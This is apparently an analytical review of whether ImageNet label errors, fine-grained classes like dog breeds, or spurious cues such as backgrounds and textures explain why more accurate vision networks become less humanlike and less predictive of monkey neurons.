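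About 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct or debatable answers, or were due to a bad label. Many were correct answers that no earlier model had proposed, so Shankar and colleagues had never reviewed them. The reviewers judged about 40% of the remaining, real mistakes to be obvious ones that a person who knew the classes would probably not make.

### Gains under better labels

If accurate networks owe their lead to labelling habits, the lead should shrink when researchers use better labels. Beyer and colleagues found that it does when they used improved labels, called ReaL. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with an extra 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of their networks, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. They concluded that a significant part of recent progress came from exploiting biases in the original labels.

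Shankar and colleagues seem to disagree. Across their 72 networks, accuracy on the official labels and multi-label accuracy were almost perfectly linearly related, and few networks changed rank. The results may differ partly because they used networks published between 2012 and 2018, whereas the best ones in the other study were newer. A straight line can also fit a wide range of accuracies well even if the slope changes near the top. Some flattening is natural too, because a network that already gets over 90% of the pictures right can't improve much.

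More important for the decline in humanlikeness, both of Beyer and colleagues' slopes are positive. Networks that do better on the official labels generally do better on the corrected ones too, though by a smaller margin. Tsipras and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more often with the predictions of more accurate networks, and Beyer and colleagues found that people judged fewer of these networks' answers to be clear mistakes. If the best networks had improved mainly by learning wrong labels, people should have agreed with them less.

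The known exceptions are small. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 270 passes through the training set instead of 90, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3% on the official labels but fell from 84.1% to 83.8% on the ReaL labels.

### How far wrong labels can move a model

A simple formula shows when wrong labels can put two models in the wrong order. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong, *a* a model's accuracy on correctly labelled pictures, and *m* the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces. Then

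observed accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong. A model that matches 90% of the correct labels (*a* = 0.90) and 5% of the wrong ones (*m* = 0.05) scores 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.05, or 84.9%. A second model is slightly worse at recognising objects (*a* = 0.89) but has learned more of the labelling habits (*m* = 0.30). It scores 85.5%, so it appears to be the better model.

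Wrong labels can add at most *e*, here six points, to a model's score, so a model that leads another by ten points must also be better on the correctly labelled pictures. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a ten-point lead could in theory come entirely from them, but the leading model would have to reproduce a share of the wrong labels more than 83 percentage points higher than the other model's.

Real models come nowhere near that. Volkov and colleagues do not report *m*, but their figures put limits on it. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, matched the official label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class. At most 42,570 of these matches could be acceptable answers on correctly labelled pictures. At least 1,370 must therefore come from the 4,150 pictures with a wrong official label, so EVA-02 reproduced at least a third of those labels.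 It gave a correct answer on another third of the 4,150 pictures, so *m* lies between about 0.33 and 0.66.

EVA-02 does benefit from the wrongly labelled pictures. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 answered 44% of them correctly and EVA-02 only 34%, but EVA-02 was far ahead on the correctly labelled pictures. Not every match with a wrong label is a learned habit, though. One picture of a sidewinder is officially labelled "Saharan horned viper", and the two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, so a model could make the same mistake without ever having seen an ImageNet label.

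Among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, the new labels reversed the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs. The models in each of these pairs had been less than 1.7 points apart. In all four, a model that had learned from pictures paired with text overtook one that relied on ImageNet's training labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of models did not change when they corrected or removed the errors they had identified.

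### Why only changes of order matter

A rank correlation depends only on how each score orders the models, so new labels can change it only if they change that order. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, multi-label scoring raised accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, but adding 8.9 points to every model's accuracy would not weaken a decline.

The same is true of the Pareto frontier, which Linsley and colleagues used to fit their trends. With the order unchanged, the same models would form the frontier and the same one would sit at its peak. Only the accuracy at the peak would change.

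Suppose 100 models have accuracies above the peak, which gives 4,950 pairs of models. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in which the more accurate model is also the more humanlike one, minus the share in which it is the less humanlike one. If the correlation is −0.5, the more accurate model is less humanlike in three quarters of the pairs. To raise the correlation to zero, new labels would have to reverse about 1,240 pairs, a quarter of the total, and every reversal would have to make the more accurate model the more humanlike one.

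The labels from Volkov and colleagues reversed the accuracy ranking of 9% of model pairs. But their ten models were fairly spread out in accuracy, and the share could be higher among a hundred models within a few points of each other. Many of the best networks are that close, so the arithmetic alone can't show whether label errors explain the decline among them.

### Neural predictivity with better labels

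Linsley and colleagues ran the most direct test in their 2025 comparison of TIMM networks with monkey neurons, using the multi-label data from Shankar and colleagues. They found the decline with both these labels and the original ones, so wrong test labels are very unlikely to have caused it.

New models lose marks on the multi-label data for correct answers that older models never gave. Of the 676 apparent mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, 221 were predictions that older models had not made, and the reviewers accepted 140 of these as correct. But correcting this would mostly raise the scores of the newest networks, which already tend to be at the accurate end of the plot, so it would be more likely to extend the decline over a wider range of accuracy than to remove it.

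The similar reversals on harder versions of ImageNet are less useful as a check on label errors, because those versions do not have cleaner labels. ImageNet-C contains distorted copies of the original pictures and keeps their labels, while ImageNet-Sketch uses new pictures of the same classes. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label for 13.4% of such pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 4.7% in ImageNet with corrected labels.

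Label errors can be even more common in tests whose pictures were chosen because models fail on them, since a wrong label makes any picture look difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test of this kind, are mislabeled. The estimate rises to 44% after a correction for label errors that the paper's automated judges probably missed.

### The human baseline

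Linsley and colleagues incorrectly describe the human scores in their comparison. They write that Shankar and colleagues measured the accuracy of five people on 80% of the ImageNet validation set. The five people labelled 1,000 validation pictures, or 2% of the set, and 1,000 pictures from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by closely copying ImageNet's methods. The 80% probably comes from the roughly 40,000 pictures that three of the five reviewed to create the multi-label data, but only half of those were from the validation set.

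This error matters for claims about which networks are better than people, because scores based on 1,000 pictures are uncertain by one or two points. It doesn't affect the trend in neural predictivity, which is calculated without the human scores.

The five people were also far from typical. All five co-authored the study and trained for about two months on pictures outside the test. During the test they could consult a long guide to the classes and 100 example pictures of each class. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture. Their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best network and 84.2% for a standard ResNet-50.

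Networks have since overtaken all five people. Vasudevan and colleagues used their updated labels to measure accuracy, and found 97.4% for the best person and 98.6% for a network called Greedy Soups. On inanimate objects alone, the person still scored slightly higher, at 99.0% against 98.8%. People make most of their errors on animals, especially dogs, so the accuracy at which a network becomes "superhuman" depends heavily on which classes ImageNet includes.

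On pictures from ImageNetV2, each person's accuracy was within one point of their accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures, but the networks' multi-label accuracy fell by about five to eight points. The same reviewers had checked the labels of both sets in the same way, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain why only the networks did worse.

### Low accuracy and training labels

Wrong test labels are an even less plausible cause of the decline that Kumar and colleagues found in judgments of visual similarity. Among their standard networks, EfficientNet-B5 scored lowest on similarity and ResNet-18 scored highest, but EfficientNet-B5 was 14.3 points more accurate on ImageNet. Even if EfficientNet-B5 had reproduced every label that Volkov and colleagues judge wrong and ResNet-18 had reproduced none, that would explain only 12 of those points. The decline in ResNets also begins at an accuracy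 of only 15–25%, which is far too low for wrong labels to matter much.

The training labels probably contain similar errors, because ImageNet's creators produced them the same way as the test labels. Beyer and colleagues tried to remove some of these errors. They split the training set into ten parts, and for each part they trained a large network on the other nine and used it to predict that part's labels. They discarded every picture whose label disagreed with the prediction, about 10% of the total.

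Networks trained on the remaining pictures did better. After 900 passes, a ResNet-50 scored 83.3% on the ReaL labels, compared with 81.6% for one trained on all the pictures. Without the cleaning, the network had scored 82.5% after 90 passes, so the longer training made it worse, apparently by giving it time to learn the wrong labels.

Longer training also lowered the Perceptual Score, but the fall began long before any overall harm from the wrong labels showed up. The deeper ResNets' scores peaked within the first few passes, whereas the ResNet-50 that Beyer and colleagues trained on all the pictures was still improving on the ReaL labels between 90 and 270 passes, from 82.5% to 82.9%.

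The timing argument does not apply to neural predictivity, which declines among networks that have finished training and are accurate enough for wrong labels to matter. Researchers could test whether wrong training labels cause that decline by training matched networks on the original and the cleaned labels and comparing how well they predict the neurons' responses. Beyer and colleagues trained such networks but compared only their accuracy.

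## Do dog breeds and other fine-grained classes explain the decline?

Narrow classes seem to make networks less humanlike, but they don't fully explain why humanlikeness falls as accuracy rises. Networks that learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes agree less with people about which objects are alike than networks that learn a few broad classes do. But in the most direct test of whether this explains the decline, cutting the number of classes reduced the difference in humanlikeness between an accurate network and a less accurate one without eliminating it.

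The hypothesis starts from the observation that people usually name things at what psychologists call the basic level, saying "dog" rather than "animal" or "Norfolk terrier". Most ImageNet classes are narrower than that. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (Wang and Cottrell, 2015) sorts the 1,000 classes into 308 basic-level categories. A network that recognised all 308 perfectly, but guessed at random among the classes within each, would score only 30.8% on ImageNet. Any higher score requires finer distinctions, and a network that learns them may reorganise its features around details such as the position of a terrier's ears instead of everyday categories.

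### Animals and objects in ImageNet

Shankar and colleagues count 410 classes of organisms and 590 of objects. The organisms include 118 dog breeds, more than the classes of wild birds, reptiles, fish and amphibians combined (116).

*Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) counts 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are extinct. The wild classes are less consistently narrow than the dog classes. Only 48% refer to a single species, and among the insects only the monarch butterfly does. The other insect classes are everyday categories like "ant" and "dragonfly".

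Twenty wildlife experts checked the 13,450 validation pictures of wild animals for this study and judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In five classes, including rock crab and kit fox, more than 90% of the labels were wrong. The experts also found that 11.9% of the wild-animal classes overlapped with another class (a meerkat is a mongoose, and both are classes) and that 11.5% had unclear definitions.

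So many wild animal labels are wrong that it is hard to separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of narrow classes. This is easier with dogs. According to Shankar and colleagues, the dog labels are of high quality because they come from picture descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, often written by the dogs' owners.

### Accuracy on dogs and on objects

The five people who took the ImageNet test for Shankar and colleagues found dogs much harder than anything else, although they had practised on dogs, especially terriers. Nine of the ten pictures that all five got wrong showed dogs, and the other showed a monkey. By contrast, 19 of the 27 pictures that all 72 networks got wrong showed objects.

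The last two columns of the table give scores on dogs and on all organisms, calculated from the published scores. This is possible because the test had one validation picture per class. The calculated scores are approximate, especially for dogs, which had only 118 pictures.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All classes | Without dogs | Objects | Dogs (calculated) | Organisms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
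| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 79 | 87 |
| AdvProp, an EfficientNet | 93.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 90 | 95 |
| FixResNeXt, the best network tested | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 92 | 96 |
| Average of the five people | 95.1 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 80 | 90 |

The best network thus beat the average person by about 12 points on dogs but trailed by more than three points on objects. Later networks have almost caught up with the best person on objects. These results support part of the hypothesis, since accurate networks have learned distinctions that even trained people find difficult.

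That does not mean recent gains in accuracy came mainly from those distinctions. FixResNeXt scored 11.3 points higher than ResNet-50 overall. Dogs contributed about 1.5 of those points, or 13%, which is barely more than their share of the classes. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points on objects and about 10 on organisms. The step from AdvProp to FixResNeXt is closer to the "last stretch" of accuracy, and most of that improvement was on objects, but a difference of 1.9 points on 1,000 pictures is too small to rely on.

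Objects can be hard to tell apart too, so the share of gains that came from fine distinctions can differ from the share that came from animals. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models. They first grouped the classes into 161 superclasses, each containing classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as French horn and cornet. The program counted an error as fine-grained if the model's wrong answer came from the same superclass as a correct label.

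Fine-grained errors made up as much as 88% of a model's errors on organisms, but at most 50% on human-made objects. These figures exclude answers that were correct under multi-label scoring. The program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits, which could inflate the count of fine-grained errors, but it doesn't seem to have done so by much. For one very accurate model, it classed 224 of 378 errors as fine-grained, while a panel of human reviewers classed 242 that way.

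So further progress on animals would have to come largely from separating look-alikes. But Peychev and colleagues found that as accuracy rose in past models, the share of errors that were severe, meaning that the program found no mitigating explanation for them, fell for both organisms and objects. For objects, it fell about three times as fast once models passed 80% on the official labels. Neural predictivity reportedly declines in this range, but models there were eliminating severe errors faster than mild ones, which is not what one would expect if they had gained accuracy mostly by learning breeds.

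### Training on fewer classes

Kumar and colleagues tested the hypothesis with two of their networks, ResNet-6 and the far more accurate ResNet-200, whose Perceptual Score was 1.5 points lower. A network with only six layers can probably learn only some of ImageNet's classes, and failing to learn the harder ones might have kept its score high. If so, ResNet-200 should catch up when there are fewer classes to learn. The researchers trained both networks on the same random subsets of 50 to 900 classes.

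The gap in Perceptual Score shrank as the number of classes fell, but ResNet-200 still scored lower, so fine-grained classes cannot fully explain the gap. They may not even be why it shrank. A subset of 50 classes contains only about a twentieth of the training pictures, so training was also much shorter if the number of passes stayed the same. Shorter training alone can raise ResNet-200's score by up to 1.9 points, which is more than the original gap.

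The experiment is also limited because dropping classes at random does not make the remaining ones any broader. If "Norfolk terrier" stays in the subset, the network must still learn it as a separate class instead of grouping all dogs together. But it has fewer similar breeds to distinguish it from. The full dataset has 117 other dog breeds, 23 of them terriers, while a random subset of 50 classes would have about six other breeds on average, only one of them a terrier. The smallest subsets thus removed most of the fine distinctions, and ResNet-200 still did worse.

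In a second version of the test, Kumar and colleagues ranked the classes by how accurately ResNet-6 recognised them, then trained both networks on only the easiest or only the hardest, again with 50 to 900 classes. The Perceptual Score depended on the number of classes, and their difficulty made little difference. If hard classes lowered the score, ResNet-200 should have scored lower when trained on the hardest classes than when trained on the same number of easy ones.

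This is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the random subsets, if the hardest classes were also the most fine-grained. Many probably were, but a class can also be hard because its objects are small or vary a lot, especially in pictures only 64 pixels wide.

The timing of the decline also suggests that fine-grained classes don't explain it. As ResNets train longer, their Perceptual Scores start to fall at 15–25% accuracy. That is below the 30.8% that a network would get by recognising every basic-level category and guessing the rest, so these networks could not yet have mastered basic-level categories, let alone breeds. The argument is weaker for vision transformers, whose scores peak at 40–50% accuracy.

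Narrow classes could still affect other measures. Learning to tell terrier breeds apart should hardly matter for judging the distorted patches used in the Perceptual Score. If fine-grained classes make a network's categories less like human ones, the effect should be clearer in tests that depend on what objects are.

### Training on broader classes

A better way to test the effect of narrow classes is to keep all the pictures and change only the labels, so that every terrier is labeled "dog". Researchers have done this several times, though not to study the decline.

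*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, one trained on the usual 1,000 classes and the other on the 308 basic-level categories. Dogs formed several clusters in the first network's features but one tight cluster in the second's. The researchers then compared both networks with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures. The network trained on the 1,000 classes explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the one trained on basic-level categories explained 57%.

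The order of training also mattered. A network trained on the basic labels first and then on the narrow ones explained only 41%, even though the second stage changed just its last block of layers. A network trained in the reverse order explained 57%. This is relevant to the decline because many of the most accurate networks are trained on other data first and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

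However, the researchers trained the basic-label network themselves but used a ready-made narrow-label network, so the two may have differed in more than their labels. Peterson and colleagues also note that an earlier network trained only on narrow labels matched people about as well as their basic-label network. This suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of labels.

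Labels can also be too broad. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained small networks on 30 basic categories such as "banana", on 10 broader ones such as "fruit", or on both in turn. They compared the networks with brain scans of three people. The network that learned broad labels and then basic ones had the highest correlation with the scans (0.538). Basic labels alone gave 0.496, and broad labels alone 0.422, the lowest. Only the difference between the highest and the lowest was statistically significant.

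On odd-one-out judgments, networks trained only on broad labels did slightly better than those trained only on basic labels (63% versus 59% when the three objects came from different broad categories). But neither set of labels was as narrow as dog breeds, and the networks had only about a million connections, compared with about 23 million in a ResNet-50.

In the newest and best-controlled experiment, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), Mehta and Bonner trained networks on the same ImageNet pictures with either the original 1,000 classes or between 2 and 64 broad ones. For each network design, they used the same training recipe regardless of the labels.

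They made most of the broad labels automatically. They passed the pictures through an existing network, found the direction in which its features varied most, and split the pictures in half along it. Each further split used the next direction and doubled the number of classes. Because these labels might carry over some of the existing network's knowledge, they also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.

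To compare a network with a brain, they calculated how much each one's responses differed between the two pictures in every pair, and then how well the two sets of differences agreed. The brain data were scans of eight people and recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. For human behaviour, they used similarities between the THINGS objects, estimated from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments.

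Networks trained with as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network on the brain data and clearly exceeded it on human similarity judgments. The eight handmade classes did as well as the 1,000 on the human scans and better on the judgments. The pattern also held for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. But broad labels don't always help. When the researchers split the pictures by their raw pixels, the resulting networks matched the brain data less well than an untrained network did.

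As the hypothesis predicts, the eight-class network's advantage on similarity judgments was largest for living things, where ImageNet's classes are narrowest. But the network was ahead in all ten broad groups examined, including groups of objects, so dog breeds cannot be the only reason.

The evidence against narrow labels is weaker for measures like neural predictivity. When Mehta and Bonner fitted a linear mapping from the networks to the human brain scans, networks trained on broad labels came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it with 32, but showed no clear advantage over it. A fitted mapping can give more weight to the features that best predict brain responses, so it may hide the harm that narrow labels do to a network's overall similarity structure. Narrow labels are therefore less likely to explain a decline in neural predictivity than a decline in odd-one-out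 accuracy.

These experiments also don't show that narrow labels make humanlikeness fall *as accuracy rises*. Most networks in the studies of the decline learned the same 1,000 classes, at least in their final stage of training. If those classes lowered every network's humanlikeness by the same amount, the whole curve would shift down without changing shape. To explain the decline, narrow labels would have to lower humanlikeness more in accurate networks than in inaccurate ones, which might happen if accurate networks learn the fine distinctions more thoroughly.

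Testing whether fine-grained classes explain the decline would require training many networks of different accuracy on both broad and narrow labels, then checking whether the decline appears only with the narrow ones. Mehta and Bonner trained four designs on both, but four points are too few to show a trend, and they measured the vision transformer after only 20 passes through the data on a 90-pass schedule. Networks trained on Ecoset, a dataset of everyday categories, are also relevant, but their training images differ as well as their labels.

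### Plotting the decline without animals

A simpler check would need no new training, because the necessary data exist. No published study appears to have plotted humanlikeness against accuracy without the animal classes. Researchers could take the networks from the 2025 comparison with monkey neurons, measure their accuracy on the 590 object classes alone, and see whether neural predictivity still falls as accuracy rises. They could also keep the animals but add up each network's probabilities within each of the 308 basic-level categories, so that any breed counts as "dog".

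Either change would probably leave most of the decline in place. As with corrected labels, rescoring can remove a decline only if it changes which networks count as more accurate. The three networks in the table above rank in the same order on objects as on all classes, and Peychev and colleagues found that official accuracy strongly predicts what share of a model's errors is of each type. Large changes in the order are therefore unlikely, except among networks with similar accuracy.

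Researchers could learn more by comparing the feature-importance alignment of networks and people separately for animals and objects, because this split would change the humanlikeness scores themselves. The split is possible because the ClickMe maps cover ImageNet pictures whose classes are known. A person can recognise a dog from its face, while a network that has to name the breed may need the coat or the ears. If narrow classes cause the decline on this measure, it should be steep for dogs and weak or absent for objects with no close look-alikes among the 1,000 classes.

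## Do backgrounds, textures and other cues peculiar to ImageNet explain the decline?

Networks trained on ImageNet often use cues that people would not, such as an angler's fingers to identify a fish. These cues could explain the decline only if the most accurate networks depended on them more than other networks do, but the best available audit suggests that they depend on them less. Also, when researchers trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people, the networks became more accurate. Nonhuman cues are therefore probably not the main cause of the decline, although the audit could have missed cues that only the newest networks use.

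### How a cue raises accuracy

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a bird feeder is clearly visible in 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. A network that associates feeders with hummingbirds can label a picture correctly even when the bird is blurred or tiny. This association causes almost no errors on ImageNet, because these feeders appear only in pictures labelled "hummingbird".

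Each cue adds very little to overall accuracy. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so if a cue helps a network classify two more of them correctly, accuracy rises by four percentage points on that class and by 0.004 points on the whole test. But Neuhaus and colleagues found such cues in 233 classes. If the cues led to two more correct answers in each of those classes, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.9 points, enough to change the order of networks near the top of the accuracy range.

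Cues can also lower accuracy when two classes share them. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks mistake many fountains for fireboats.

People use context too, so relying on it does not by itself make a network less humanlike. Vasudevan and colleagues found that their very accurate network sometimes made mistakes because it relied too much on an object's surroundings, and sometimes because it failed to use context that made its answer implausible. Unlike people, though, networks can label an image "hummingbird" when it shows only a feeder.

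Textures are a slightly different case, because a cat's fur is part of the cat and so is not strictly a spurious cue. But a network that identifies a cat from a patch of fur alone, regardless of the animal's shape, is still not recognising cats as people do.

### Recognition from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how accurate a network can be if it sees only local details. The paper introduced BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that divides a picture into small overlapping patches. In BagNet33, each patch is 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The network calculates how strongly each patch suggests each of the 1,000 classes, averages these scores over all the patches, and picks the class with the highest average. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so a picture of five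 unconnected wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet33 had the official label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the pictures. A version limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Fel and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 63.0% for BagNet33, so a network can classify most ImageNet pictures correctly without using the overall shape of any object.

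BagNet's design also makes it easy to see which patches it relied on. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up in photos. It recognised book jackets by their text and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. It also used more sensible cues, such as animals' eyes and legs, and largely ignored the forest behind a deer.

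Brendel and Bethge then looked for the same strategy in ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures with an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys overall shape. VGG16's accuracy (apparently also counting its top five guesses) fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. But the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's internal activity, which probably made the test easier for VGG16 than for people.

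More accurate networks behaved less like BagNet. In one experiment, Brendel and Bethge covered parts of a picture separately and then all at once. If a network adds up local evidence, as BagNet does, the effect of covering all the parts at once should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG16 when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper, more accurate networks.

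In another experiment, they covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to BagNet33, about 13% of the picture. The networks' average probability for their leading class was then 0.19 for VGG16, 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for ResNet-152. The deeper networks thus seem to combine information from larger areas. These networks are all old, so the experiments cannot show whether the pattern continues among the most accurate recent ones.

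The ClickMe results also suggest that the most accurate networks aren't the only ones that rely on local texture. BagNet33 scored 22%, the same as the ConvNeXt, which was the most accurate network tested. If texture explains BagNet33's low score, relying on it can make a network unlike people even at an accuracy of only 63%. The ConvNeXt may have scored low for a different reason.

Texture is unlikely to explain why accurate networks did worse on the animal test, since BagNet33 matched people best on that test. Reliance on backgrounds could explain it, because the test showed parts of objects in greyscale against a scrambled background, and a network that relied on the usual surroundings would do poorly.

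### Searching ImageNet for spurious cues

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes for cues that alone could make a network predict the class. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading pictures. For each class, they identified the main ways the network's activity varied across the training pictures. They then altered a plain grey picture to bring out each of these variations as strongly as possible. If the result looked like a bird feeder and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a spurious cue.

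One researcher reviewed ten components per class and the training pictures that activated each one most strongly, and a second researcher checked the cues the first had found. They agreed on 322 cues in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas, and flags for flagpoles. An earlier search by other researchers used looser criteria and found 630 cues in 357 classes.

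The team also collected real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. Three ordinary networks misclassified many of these photographs in the same way as the network used in the search, so the cues probably come from ImageNet's pictures rather than a quirk of one network. For a few classes, networks may not have learned the object at all. For example, hockey pucks are often tiny or invisible in ImageNet pictures, and networks seem to recognise the class by the players and the rink.

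In another audit, *ImageNet-X* (2022), annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation pictures with typical pictures of its class and noted which of sixteen factors, such as pose or something blocking the object, made it unusual. These annotations can help researchers find the kinds of pictures a network fails on, but they don't directly show which cues the network used.

*UNBOX* (2026) describes a way to find which cues a classifier uses without access to its training data or internal activity. In one example, the surroundings typical of outdoor sports mattered more for "baseball player" than anything specific to baseball, so the classifier confused it with soccer. The paper reports that vision transformers relied even more on scenes and geometric patterns, but only from selected examples. Neuhaus and colleagues compared many more networks and found no clear difference between transformers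 and convolutional networks.

### Do more accurate networks rely on cues more?

Neuhaus and colleagues assembled a test called Spurious ImageNet to compare networks. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, none containing the object that the cue suggests. A network's score on a class is the chance that it gives a higher probability for that class to a random picture of the object than to a random picture of the cue alone. The overall score is the average across the 100 classes. A score of 0.5 means the network can't tell the two kinds of picture apart, and 1 means it always ranks the object above the cue.

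More accurate networks generally scored better, meaning the cues misled them less. Based on published scores, the correlation between accuracy and this score is 0.47 among the 23 ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet, and 0.82 among the 15 of those with at least 84% accuracy. It is 0.67 among the 22 networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. If the last few points of accuracy came mainly from these cues, the correlations should be negative.

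The table gives some of the scores, with and without a correction that reduces a network's use of the cues.

| Network | Earlier training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Spurious ImageNet score | Accuracy after correction (%) | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading pictures | None | 57.4 | 0.630 | 56.8 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2 | 0.851 | 81.2 | 0.860 |
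| ResNet-101 | None | 82.8 | 0.748 | 82.8 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8 | 0.803 | 84.8 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1 | 0.882 | 87.1 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 0.910 | 87.0 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 88.6 | 0.921 | 88.6 | 0.927 |
| EVA-G | Other large datasets | 89.8 | 0.919 | 89.8 | 0.925 |

The correction works on the numbers from which a network calculates its final probabilities. The number for class *k*, *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*), is a constant plus a contribution *α*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) from each component *l*. If *S*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of components that the researchers judged spurious, the corrected number is

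*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) − Σ<sub>*l* ∈ *S*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> max(*α*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*), 0).

A bird feeder then can't raise the score for "hummingbird" through those components. To correct other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the directions in each network's activity that best matched the original components.

The correction lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, except in some versions of ResNet-50, which lost up to 0.7. These small losses seem to be only weak evidence that accuracy barely depends on the cues, because the correction also changed the most accurate networks very little. EVA-G's score rose only from 0.919 to 0.925, so it may still have been using most of the cues it used before.

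The network on which the researchers ran their search is more informative, because the correction worked much better there. It closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. If closing the rest of the gap lowered accuracy at the same rate, the total loss would be under two points. This is only a rough estimate for a fairly inaccurate network, but neural predictivity declines over a much wider range of accuracy, from about 70% to about 90%.

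Spurious ImageNet is biased against four particular networks and others like them, because it includes a photograph only if it fooled at least two of those four. A high score can also hide a serious problem. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 on "quill", yet classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills.

The most important limitation is that all the cues came from a search of one ResNet-50. A newer network could have learned subtler cues that this search would miss, which would make its score look too good.

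Linsley and colleagues suspect such cues. In their 2025 paper, they write that the most accurate networks exploit background textures, overall image statistics and even labels, and they present maps in which a vision transformer relies on watermarks and backgrounds. But a few example maps cannot show that this reliance grows with accuracy.

The 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues found similar evidence using the monkey recordings. In a very accurate ResNet, the units that best predicted the neurons' responses reacted strongly to backgrounds. The best-predicting units in a much smaller ResNet-18 trained without labels did too, so this sensitivity to backgrounds isn't limited to large or highly accurate networks.

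Training on ImageNet does seem to strengthen reliance on the cues. Neuhaus and colleagues tested many of the ImageNet-21k networks before and after fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes, and all but two, both Swin transformers, scored lower afterwards. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders. Fine-tuning could therefore make networks in general less humanlike, but the accurate ones were still less vulnerable to the cues afterwards than the inaccurate ones.

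EVA-G fits the cue explanation particularly poorly. It is among the networks that these cues mislead least, yet EVA-02, from the same family, predicted monkey neurons only about as well as the much older MobileNetV3. Almost all the networks in this audit came from the TIMM library, as did those in the 2025 comparison with monkey neurons, so researchers could check directly whether, among equally accurate networks, those that rely more on the cues predict neurons less well. Nobody seems to have done so yet.

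### Corrupted pictures, sketches and unusual poses

Another way to test the explanation is to measure accuracy on pictures where ImageNet's usual cues are missing or unhelpful and see whether the decline remains.

Linsley and colleagues (2025) replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on harder tests, citing ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and places. They report "similar reversals" but give no numbers, so it is unclear how steep the declines in humanlikeness were, at what accuracy they began, or whether the three tests gave equally strong results.

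The tests also remove different cues. ImageNet-C is the weakest check on spurious cues, because a blurred picture of a tench still contains the angler's hands. Sketches lack natural textures and most of the usual backgrounds. ObjectNet keeps natural textures but shows objects outside their usual surroundings, so it is the best of the three tests of reliance on backgrounds. A clear decline on both ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet would be fairly strong evidence that neither textures nor backgrounds had inflated the accuracy of the least humanlike networks.

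Even then, the tests would be only partly independent of ImageNet. The networks all trained on ImageNet, at least in their final stage, and the tests use classes they learned from it. A network that recognises ImageNet objects well will usually do well on new pictures of the same objects. If the networks rank in nearly the same order on the new tests as on ImageNet, a similar decline is almost inevitable.

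The reversals are evidence against the idea that the accurate networks' lead comes only from cues peculiar to ImageNet. But a new accuracy test, like corrected labels, does not change the networks, so ImageNet training may still have made the accurate ones less humanlike.

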